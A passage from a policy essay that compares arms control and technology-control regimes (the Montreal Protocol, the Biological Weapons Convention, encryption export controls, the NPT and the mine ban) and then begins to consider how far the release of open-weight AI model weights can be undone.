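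In a statement from CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, Montzka called the episode "a major test of the Montreal Protocol" and said that the treaty appeared to have passed. EIA's campaigners had argued in 2018 that the size of the illegal trade proved the treaty's enforcement inadequate. They have a point, since the Protocol's reporting system had recorded zero production throughout. But the treaty did give other governments a forum in which to press China, and it bound China to an obligation that China had accepted and could not easily disown.

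### What the air can miss

Secret production of CFC-11 was unusually easy to detect because legal production had ended, so any rise in emissions was suspicious. Even so, about five years passed between the start of the rise and the publication of the finding. This method also works only if the banned thing leaks, as a gas does, and a file on a private computer may not.

Smaller violations could escape notice. The 2018 estimate of a single year's global emissions was uncertain by 1,500 to 3,000 tonnes. A workshop that made 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year and let a quarter escape would add only 250 tonnes. A monitoring station downwind might detect that, but most of the world has no such station. If the illegal foam makers had been in a region without one, scientists would probably have known that somebody was cheating but not where.

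The parties to the Protocol have been discussing new monitoring stations for years, especially in the Global South. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, they again failed to decide because they could not agree on matters such as the arrangements for host countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They also postponed a decision on better licensing, data reporting and measures against illegal trade. Monitoring of the ozone layer itself is getting worse. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a warning from the World Meteorological Organization that the ability to track the layer's long-term recovery is disappearing.

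### HFC-23 and other unexplained gases

The largest current discrepancy between reported and estimated emissions involves HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-23 warms the planet more than 12,000 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Since 2020 the Kigali Amendment has required its parties to destroy HFC-23 as far as they can. The paper *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* put global emissions at 14,000 tonnes in 2023. That was below the 2019 peak of 17,300 tonnes but five times what countries had reported for 2021.

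In September 2025 the Protocol's Scientific Assessment Panel reached almost the same total and could not explain between 9,600 and 13,300 tonnes of it. The gap had widened from 2015 to 2018, while a few developing countries reported destroying more of the gas. If those reports had been accurate, emissions should have fallen. Some factories may have vented gas that their governments counted as destroyed, but an unknown source is also possible.

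HFC-23 ought to be easier to control than CFC-11 in foam. Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* says that a small number of chemical plants, including about two dozen in China, probably produce most of it, and that properly run incinerators can destroy 99.9 per cent of it at little cost. Samples from Gosan suggest that China was still emitting large amounts after it ratified the Kigali Amendment in 2021. Scientists know which plants to suspect, but they cannot tell from outside which incinerators are switched off. At the Kigali meeting in 2026, the parties encouraged countries to share emissions data voluntarily and asked the panel for more analysis.

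Emissions of several other ozone-depleting gases also remain unexplained. Global emissions of carbon tetrachloride hardly fell between 2010 and 2019 and have been above expectations for many years. Concentrations of five less common CFCs rose between 2010 and 2020. Three of these can leak from factories that make HFCs, and the leaks may be lawful under the feedstock exemption. The other two, CFC-13 and CFC-112a, have no known current use. The exemption makes cheating harder to detect because molecules from a lawful leak are identical to those from an illegal factory.

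## Germs and encryption software: control of things that can be copied

Bacteria in a freezer or a program on a computer, unlike CFC-11, normally leave no trace in the air, and their owners can copy them at will. Governments have tried to control both. Most have joined a 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, and the United States spent about two decades trying to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad.

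### What the Biological Weapons Convention bans

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of biological weapons, as it did with gas. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, the convention was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, and it now has 189 parties. They promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, to destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes, and not to help anyone else get them.

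The ban depends on purpose, like the later one on chemical weapons. A party may keep germs and toxins in types and quantities that fit peaceful or protective work, such as making vaccines. Britain's first draft would also have banned weapons research and provided for inspections. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) points out that American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where a veto can block an inquiry. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council rejected its call for an inquiry.

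Counting stocks of living agents would have achieved less than counting gas shells did. An army that destroys 999 of every 1,000 shells has to manufacture replacements. If it destroys the same share of a living agent but keeps the equipment to grow it, the remaining thousandth needs only ten doublings to return to the original amount, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A government can therefore give up its whole stockpile and lose very little if it keeps a sample, a production plant and some trained staff.

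### The Soviet programme

Politburo papers show that in November 1986 Soviet officials proposed destroying the stockpile and keeping the rest of the biological weapons programme, which had by then been illegal for 11 years.

The United States announced the end of its own programme in November 1969, partly because the Nixon administration saw little military use for germs, and destroyed its stocks by the end of 1972. The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the treaty opened for signature. The Soviet programme became by far the largest and most sophisticated ever, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, some of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven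 or eight plants were kept ready for a major war and together could have begun making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order.

In 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the treaty gave them no way to check. Better evidence came in October 1989, when the director of a Soviet research institute defected to Britain.

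British and American leaders and officials then pressed Moscow as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev kept denying that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992, and that September Russia agreed to open its military sites to British and American visitors. Talks on the details broke down in 1996. Western aid for converting the civilian plants gave outsiders access to them, but three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

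Inspectors with a right of access might well have noticed something wrong at dozens of large sites. The Soviet case is therefore better evidence of the harm of leaving out inspections than of any special difficulty in controlling things that can be regrown.

### The inspection protocol of 2001

In 1995 the parties began negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen the treaty, according to Whitehair and Brugger in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. Under the draft, governments would have declared certain sites and international staff would have visited some of them. By July 2001 the chairman, Tibor Toth, had produced a 218-page compromise text. More than 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part supported it as the basis for a final decision, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. On 25 July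 the United States rejected the text and said no changes could make it work.

In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, argued that inspections suited to chemistry would fail in biology. Chemical precursors are economical to make in relatively few plants, which are recognisable because they have to handle toxic and corrosive substances. Almost any sizeable biological facility, however, could do weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of them, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that earlier efforts even considered restricting breweries, because some of their equipment could also be used in a weapons programme.

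If a hypothetical country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 500 of them more or less at random, and receives 50 visits a year, any particular site has a 0.5 per cent chance of a visit each year. A cheating government would presumably leave its secret site off the list, which makes the chance smaller still. Mahley added that visits could expose trade secrets and research on defences against germs. A competitor can learn the size of a factory's market just from the factory's capacity.

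The talks might have failed anyway, because some delegations wanted members to abolish their separate export controls once the protocol took effect, and the United States and its allies would not accept that.

Inspections can also hinder a weapons programme without finding it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, cites cases in Iraq, the Soviet Union and Japan in which the mere prospect of a visit from inspectors or police led people to stop work, move equipment or destroy documents and stocks. Such interruptions are especially damaging in biology because living agents are sensitive to changes in their surroundings. UN inspectors in Iraq also noticed that it had imported far more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to having made biological weapons. But the inspectors still needed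 four years, even with the sweeping powers they had after Iraq's defeat in war. Mahley was probably right that routine visits would seldom catch anyone, but he gave too little weight to how much they could disrupt a programme.

The treaty still had no inspections in 2026. A working group has spent four years preparing recommendations for a review conference in 2027. After its August session it had five negotiating days left, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates had made progress on a body to review new science but still disagreed about transfers of biological materials and equipment. Some wanted easier access for peaceful purposes, while others wanted to keep the right to refuse transfers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded the group in December that the treaty has no way to verify compliance,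 according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

Other fields have this gap too. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 arms control treaties and found that nearly 40 per cent have no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, so the politics of the time may have contributed as much to the protocol's failure as the nature of germs did.

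### Why attacks have been rare

Almost all known victims of germ warfare were Chinese people, mostly civilians, whom Japan attacked in the years up to 1945. *A Short History of Biological Warfare* (Carus, 2017) describes the known uses since then as unsophisticated, essentially no more advanced than German sabotage in the First World War. Carus's earlier review, *What do we really know about the history of biological weapons use?* (2015), found that illicit use had been more common than many people realise but had fairly limited effects.

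One reason is that germs make poor weapons for most purposes. They act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side. Lewis considers them easy to create but hard to use, and names only two cases in which they were used, one in a salad bar and one in a subway car. This list omits the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent the letters, so they are not evidence that an amateur could carry out such an attack.

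Most governments also regard germ warfare as shameful, and even the Soviet Union hid its programme instead of defending it. The effect of this norm by itself is hard to judge, because leaders can easily condemn a weapon they have little use for.

Lewis's view that biological weapons are easy to create conflicts with the history of weapons programmes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, found that development is slow and expensive and rarely meets expectations, however much a government spends. Much of the necessary skill is tacit: people learn it through practice and cannot fully write it down. When Soviet managers sent an anthrax weapon designed in Russia to a plant in Kazakhstan, the staff received samples and extensive instructions but could not make it. Its designers had to work beside them, and the whole process took five years. Lewis and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley may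 partly be talking about different things, since growing a germ is much easier than turning it into a reliable weapon. The Soviet case also shows that a determined state can eventually succeed.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI will remove this obstacle, because a novice cannot recognise the errors in a model's instructions and even correct instructions do not teach laboratory skills. In 2025, however, several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The Soviet experience came long before these models, so it cannot show how much expert advice from a model would help.

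### Encryption as a munition

Copying software takes far less skill. Encryption depends on a secret number called a key. Someone without the key can try every possible one, but each extra bit (binary digit) in the key doubles the number of possibilities. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American campaign group, built a machine for under $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed it could try every 40-bit key in 12 seconds and every 56-bit key in nine days, but trying every 128-bit key would take more than 100 billion billion years.

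Until the 1970s, governments made and used nearly all serious encryption. Then banks and computer networks began to need it, and in 1976 academics published public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, feared it would no longer be able to read them.

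*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes how the NSA next tried and failed to persuade the government's science foundation to stop funding the research. The agency then warned an engineering society that a conference on cryptography would break the arms-export rules, which led to bad publicity and hearings in Congress. In 1979 the NSA tried talking to universities, which agreed to a limited security review of research papers. The arrangement worked for a while because researchers accepted that the agency had a legitimate concern.

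The United States classed encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a licence to export them. Americans could use encryption of any strength within the country. From 1992 companies could get quick approval to export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. The government also promoted key escrow, though few customers wanted it. Under this system, a trusted body holds a copy of each key so that investigators with legal authority can read the messages.

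### PGP, a printed book and a lawsuit

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong encryption. Others posted it on American networks, and copies soon appeared abroad. By 1992 programmers in Europe and New Zealand were helping to produce an improved version. In 1993 the US Customs Service began a criminal investigation into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why. By then PGP had spread too widely for a conviction to remove it from circulation.

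The export rules did not apply to books. In 1994 the State Department let a textbook containing encryption code leave the country but blocked the export of a disk with the same code. The following year MIT Press published PGP's source code, the instructions that programmers write, as a book. In 1997 Zimmermann's company printed the code of a newer version, and volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages and rebuilt the program from them, without anyone breaking American law.

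Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, challenged the rules in court in 1995. He wanted to publish the code and discuss it with other researchers without a licence. A federal judge in California ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and later that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. An appeal panel agreed by two to one in May 1999. The full appeal court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. The case weakened the controls but did not produce a final ruling against them.

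Other countries' export controls had a gap too. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which exporting countries coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods, exempted software in the public domain, meaning software that anyone may freely pass on. In December 1998 its 33 members agreed to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, but they kept that exemption, so a programmer in many of these countries could still lawfully put PGP on the internet for anyone to download. The Arrangement takes decisions by consensus, as Wasil and colleagues note, and its members apply the controls through their own laws.

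### Which controls lasted

The controls worked better on large companies such as Microsoft and Netscape, which had offices, revenue and export licences to lose and could not hide what they sold. Netscape offered a 128-bit version of its web browser to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. Lotus, which made office software, used 64-bit keys abroad but gave the NSA a way to recover 24 of those bits, which left only 40 for the agency to guess. Most customers used whatever came with the product, so the rules weakened encryption for millions of people.

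Washington relaxed the limits in stages.

| From | What companies could export |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys, after a quick review |
| January 1997 | 56-bit keys, if the company promised to add a way for the authorities to recover them |
| December 1998 | 56-bit keys without that promise |
| January 2000 | Retail products of any key length after a single review, except to a few embargoed countries |

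The 2000 rules also let people publish encryption source code online if they told the government where to find it.

Vermeer concludes that the controls very probably limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users, including the people who most worried the intelligence agencies, could still get it. There is also some evidence that American companies lost sales to foreign competitors. Encryption spread more slowly inside the United States too, which left computers there less secure. Some of the damage lasted much longer than the rules. In 2015, researchers found that an attacker could make many websites and browsers use the old export-grade keys, which were by then trivial to break.

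### RAND on physical and non-physical assets

Vermeer compares encryption with three other technologies.

| Technology | Poses serious risks | Dual-use | Hard for newcomers to develop | Has physical parts that governments can control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

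The ratings for genetic engineering describe the 1970s, when researchers voluntarily halted some experiments until they agreed on safety rules. The "no" for dual-use excludes biological weapons, which Vermeer treats separately.

Vermeer finds that governments find it much harder to control non-physical assets, such as knowledge and software, than physical ones. Rules on secrecy and intellectual property are often necessary but not sufficient, and successful control systems concentrate on physical things. Nuclear controls focus on material, tests and delivery systems, because nobody can take back a secret once it has spread. Vermeer therefore advises governments to be wary of any AI policy that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. The nuclear model would suit AI better if dangerous systems continued to need large resources and physical equipment, such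 as the advanced chips that American export rules already cover.

Germs do not fit neatly on either side of this division, because they are physical but anyone with the right equipment can multiply them.

Vermeer also puts great weight on agreement about the purpose of the controls. Companies and researchers increasingly rejected the limits on encryption as banks, shops and hospitals came to depend on it. In 1996 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that "the advantages of more widespread use of cryptography outweigh the disadvantages". The American government dropped its main export limits partly because they were hurting the country's economy and security, though police and intelligence agencies still object to some kinds of encryption.

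The release of PGP is therefore weak evidence about whether states can control a copyable thing that most of them consider dangerous. If governments had feared PGP as much as they fear smallpox, they could have made it a crime to possess it, ordered network operators to remove it and closed the Wassenaar exemption. Some people would have kept hidden copies, and the program could have spread again from any one of them. But companies would not have built such encryption into their products, and far fewer people would have used it.

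## What the late agreements had in common

Most governments never shared the US government's wish to hold back encryption, while every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. The six cases also differ in many other ways.

| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Landmines | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Germ weapons | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What had spread | Physics and reactors; five states had tested weapons | Know-how and ordinary chemical industry | Finished mines, in about 130 countries | Products in homes worldwide | Microbiology; a few state programmes | Published mathematics, then free software |
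| What the agreement limited | New owners and transfers | Making, holding, transfer and use | Making, holding, transfer and use | Production and consumption | Making, holding and transfer | Export from the United States |
| Bottleneck | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Weak: some precursors | None | Large plants, about 20 main companies | Skill more than material | None for copying; a few big software companies |
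| Substitute | An ally's protection, for some | Conventional and nuclear weapons | Disputed | Other chemicals and processes | Other weapons | Weaker keys |
| How violations show | Inspections, intelligence, tests | Casualties, samples, inspections | Injuries, field reports | Gas in the air | Defectors, outbreaks | Copies appear abroad |
| Who stayed out | India, Israel, Pakistan | Egypt, Israel, North Korea, South Sudan | United States, Russia, China and others | No UN member | A few states | Not a treaty |
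| What went on afterwards | Nine states have warheads | Attacks in Syria, poisonings | New mines laid by non-members and armed groups | Leaks from banks and feedstock; secret CFC-11 | The Soviet programme | PGP spread worldwide |

Whether these controls worked depends on how success is defined. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) count an agreement as successful if it restrains what states develop, build, deploy or use, and they accept that few agreements are never violated. By that standard, all four late agreements partly succeeded. The Biological Weapons Convention did worse because it failed to restrain the country with the largest programme.

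### Wanting a limit and being able to keep one

Scharre and Lamberth reviewed attempts at arms control from ancient times to the present and distinguished desirability from feasibility. Desirability is whether states want a weapon limited. Governments weigh its military value against its horribleness, meaning the suffering it causes, the danger to civilians and the threat to political stability. Feasibility is whether a limit could last if states wanted it, which depends on how clear the rule is, whether armies can obey it in practice, whether other states can check compliance, and how many countries have to agree.

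States can want a limit and still be unable to keep it. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain both avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz.

Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, compare nuclear weapons with gas to show what makes arms control desirable. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, yet most states have given up gas while the nuclear powers keep their warheads. Lamberth and Scharre attribute the difference to military value, and conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable.

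The framework fits the other cases fairly well. Most governments wanted germ weapons gone but had no good way to check whether others had given them up. The mine ban is clear and easy to obey, but the countries that owned the most mines did not want it. Under the NPT, a government could give up its own chance of a bomb because it cared more about keeping its neighbours from getting one. For CFCs, commercial value played a part similar to that of military value for weapons, and CFCs were a small share of DuPont's business.

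Arguing that armies gave up gas because it had little value is circular if the only evidence of its low value is that they gave it up. But masks and protective suits are independent evidence that gas had become less useful against a modern army. Syria's forces still found it useful for years against people who mostly had neither.

### Conditions that fit some cases and not others

The NPT and the Montreal Protocol were much easier to apply because the technologies they covered depended on a scarce material or a small number of producers. Members of the mine ban have destroyed tens of millions of mines, even though mines need only cheap and common parts. A government that has decided to give up a weapon can do so without such limits on supply, but the limits matter for governments and armed groups that have not. Libya had drawings of a nuclear bomb but could not enrich the uranium, whereas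 insurgents in the Sahel can make mines from fertiliser.

The prospect of substitutes helped governments agree to cut CFCs, and armies could replace gas with ordinary explosives. The NPT is an exception, since no other weapon does what a nuclear bomb does. Counting an ally's protection as a substitute would make South Korea fit the pattern, but not Sweden, which was officially neutral, and broadening the definition to fit every case would leave it explaining very little. Having a substitute is also not enough to ensure restraint, since the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads and still built the largest germ weapons programme in history.

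Low military value is not a general rule either, because more than 180 states have renounced nuclear weapons, though few of them had any to give up. A weapon's value can also change, as the value of mines did for Finland after Russia invaded Ukraine. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. He found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare." The mine ban requires such restraint of members fighting a non-member, and five members near Russia have now withdrawn from it.

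The United States and the Soviet Union led the negotiations for the NPT and prepared the ground for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Lamberth and Scharre think the Cold War made this easier, because other countries could follow once two governments had agreed. The mine ban is again the exception, since Canada and other smaller powers concluded it without the countries that owned the most mines. Powerful sponsors also don't guarantee compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the text of the Biological Weapons Convention between them, and the Soviet Union then violated it on a vast scale.

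Countries that joined the Montreal Protocol got money or protected their trade. Chemical companies in countries outside the Chemical Weapons Convention risked losing customers. Wasil and colleagues add that the IAEA supports its members' peaceful work in nuclear energy, and the OPCW does the same in chemistry. The mine ban offers much less. A country outside it loses no trade, though one with minefields may find it easier to get help with clearance if it joins. Threats can also bring a state in, as when Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention to avoid airstrikes, but Syria went on hiding weapons.

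It helps if outsiders can see violations, but nearly all members of the mine ban met its stockpile rule even though the treaty has no inspectors. Formal verification is unusual outside nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two other major arms control agreements since the Second World War that had them: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which its parties have abandoned. Detecting a violation also does not guarantee a response. Inspectors caught North Korea separating undeclared plutonium, and it still built a bomb.

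Lamberth and Scharre also favour simple rules. They find that in wartime, states have generally kept total bans better than rules that allow some uses of a weapon. The Montreal Protocol is complicated, with weighted totals, two timetables and a list of exemptions, but factory managers and customs officers apply it in peacetime, with lawyers to consult and years to adjust. American and Soviet negotiators also agreed on some very complicated missile limits, but these too applied to building weapons in peacetime, and they needed the consent of only two governments.

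The mine ban lacked four of these conditions, since it had no bottleneck, no superpower behind it, no trade advantage and no inspectors. It is also the only one of the four late agreements that several members have left. This is weak evidence because it is only one case, but these conditions may affect how long an agreement lasts more than whether states conclude it.

### How much harm the remainder can do

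Each of these agreements left some of what it restricted in existence. The harm from CFCs is roughly proportional to the amount emitted. The scientific advisers' estimates for the unexpected CFC-11 emissions imply that 300,000 tonnes or a little more would delay the ozone layer's recovery by a year, so 5,000 tonnes would delay it by about six days.

The relationship is only approximate, and CFCs already in the air keep destroying ozone for decades. But if governments stop 99 per cent of emissions, they prevent about 99 per cent of the new damage. The Protocol can therefore work despite quite a lot of cheating. Secret production of CFC-11 may have reached 2 to 10 per cent of the world's 1987 output of all CFCs, but the ozone layer is still recovering.

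Two per cent of the world's nuclear warheads, by contrast, is about 245, and a common estimate is that a single bomb had killed around 140,000 people in Hiroshima by the end of 1945. Governments have cut the number of warheads by more than four-fifths since the 1980s. That lowers the chance of an accident or a theft and would make the worst possible war less destructive, but the remaining warheads could still destroy every large city in the countries at war. A treaty that abolished nuclear weapons would need almost perfect compliance, because one hidden bomb could give its owner great power over states that had none.

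Gas and mines fall in between. The rockets fired at Ghouta carried a small part of Syria's chemicals and killed more than 1,000 people, far fewer than a nuclear bomb can kill. If deminers remove half the mines from a district, they probably prevent about half the injuries. But a farmer gains very little from a field that still has one mine somewhere in it.

With germs and software, how much is left over hardly matters, because a laboratory can regrow its stock from a sample and a program can spread again from one surviving copy. Germs are harder to bring back as a weapon than software, since that still takes equipment and skill.

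The NPT is an exception to this last rule too. It left existing arsenals in place and aimed mainly to prevent new ones, so it was able to restrain many states even though the remaining weapons could do enormous harm. How quickly the harm shrinks seems to determine how much cheating an agreement can survive, which is separate from whether states will sign it.

### Do treaties work in general?

Six cases are too few to establish a rule, though they can show that a rule has exceptions. In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published a broader review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. According to *Do International Treaties Work?* in *Nautilus*, about 82 of these gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies. The team analysed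 53 treaties in all.

The team found that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but found no significant intended effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. Some results were perverse. For example, countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had more child labour afterwards. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit because they expect few consequences for breaking them.

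Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only feature of a treaty's design that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. The researchers had said in advance, in the protocol *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, that they would compare treaties by enforcement and by number of parties, so they are less likely to have found the pattern by trying many comparisons.

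Even so, the finding is based on only two treaties with enforcement mechanisms. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that two of the five environmental treaties had such mechanisms, while none of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did. Anything else unusual about those two treaties could explain why they differed from the other 31. Because none of the security treaties had an enforcement mechanism, the comparison offers no direct evidence on whether enforcement makes security treaties work better.

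The headline result also needs care. A study that finds no significant effect may simply have too little data, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have not studied many treaties rigorously enough to detect benefits. The team also had to put very different outcomes, such as child labour and pollution, on one scale. It converted each result to a z-statistic:

z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

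The standard error is the typical size of the random error in the estimate. An effect of 10 with a standard error of 5 gives a z of 2, while an effect of 1 with a standard error of 0.25 gives a z of 4. A small effect measured precisely can therefore have a higher z than a large effect measured imprecisely.

Some treaties are hard to evaluate because so many countries joined them. Researchers often compare countries that joined a treaty with countries that did not, but every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, so there is no comparison group. They have to study the years before everyone had joined, or rely on simulations of a world without the treaty.

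Poirier and Hoffman also found signs that treaties had weaker effects when more countries negotiated them, perhaps because negotiators water down the text to satisfy everyone. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a clear exception, since its negotiators agreed to strict duties by consensus. Measured effects were larger around the time of signing than after ratification or entry into force. Negotiations may change behaviour before the law applies, and several countries stopped exporting mines before the Ottawa Convention existed. Or governments may have signed because they had already decided to change.

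Political scientists have long disputed that last possibility. In 2005 Jana von Stein argued that treaties mostly screen, meaning that they attract states that would have behaved the same way without them. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply to von Stein, accepts that treaties screen but argues that they can also constrain, much as an entrance exam both picks out good students and makes them study. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's work on the NPT suggests that it does constrain states somewhat, contrary to the general result for security treaties, though CSIS thinks statistics may never settle the question.

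### The agreements that governments never reached

The four late agreements show that agreement is possible after a technology has spread, but not how likely it is. They are well known because governments concluded them, and they would look the same whether governments had tried to limit eight widespread technologies and succeeded half the time, or had tried 80 times and succeeded one time in 20.

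Some attempts at agreement failed, and these are easier to forget. The 1946 American plan for international control of nuclear materials was never adopted, and the talks on inspecting biological sites collapsed in 2001. More recently, negotiations on a UN treaty on plastics, which are at least as widespread as CFCs ever were, broke down for a second time in August 2025 after 12 days without progress on the text. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* describes a commentary in which Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater argue that environmental treaties generally produce many meetings and decisions but very little practical effect.

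Scharre and Lamberth's review is a better sample than the four treaties because it includes attempts that failed. They conclude that arms control is the exception when states compete over weapons. Even their list leaves out technologies that nobody seriously proposed to limit. Without a full list of attempts, no one can calculate a reliable success rate.

Testing these conditions also requires looking at failed attempts, since a feature that successful treaties share may be just as common among the failures. Early rules on submarine warfare, for instance, were clear. A submarine had to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking the ship. Germany at first tried to comply in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship, and the restraint did not last.

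## What can and cannot be undone after AI model weights are published

Governments have never agreed to withdraw an AI model that anyone could already download, so there is no treaty record to study. Companies have tried to withdraw models several times, and what happened to the copies gives some idea of what governments would face.

### How many people have the files

Most of the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. American companies also publish weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, and Amazon released Ergo more recently.

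*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the programming work that made Anthropic, which sells closed models, so much money. It reports that Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. That is about twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March.

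Developers usually publish weights on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models. By mid-2025 it held more than 200,000 text-generation models, according to *Beyond the Binary*, and a large share of these were modified versions of a much smaller number of originals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports over 3 million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. Automated systems often download the same file repeatedly, so this is not a count of people. It also leaves out copies that people pass to one another, so nobody knows how many copies exist.

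A copy is useful only to somebody with a computer that can run it. The main limit is memory, which has to hold all the weights at once:

memory for the weights = number of weights × bytes per weight

Developers often store each weight in two bytes, but can round it to about half a byte with little loss of quality. The table applies the formula to a small, a medium-sized and a very large model. The largest, GLM-5.3, appears twice because published figures for its size differ. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion weights, while eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) gives 700 billion for the model GLM-5.3 is built on.

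| Model | Weights | Memory at two bytes | Memory at half a byte | What can run the smaller version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 42 GB | 11 GB | A good laptop or gaming computer |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 234 GB | 59 GB | One data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory |
| GLM-5.3, lower figure | 320 billion | 640 GB | 160 GB | At least three such chips |
| GLM-5.3, higher figure | 700 billion | 1,400 GB | 350 GB | At least five such chips |

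Few households own several data-centre chips, but anyone with a credit card can rent them by the hour. Small models also improve quickly. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists the group's August 2025 finding that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

### Three to seven months behind

To measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, researchers take an open model's score on a set of tests and look up when a closed model first reached it. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute did this for hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using two kinds of test. One kind used 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a specialist with ten years' experience. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June,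 did about as well as the best closed models of February.

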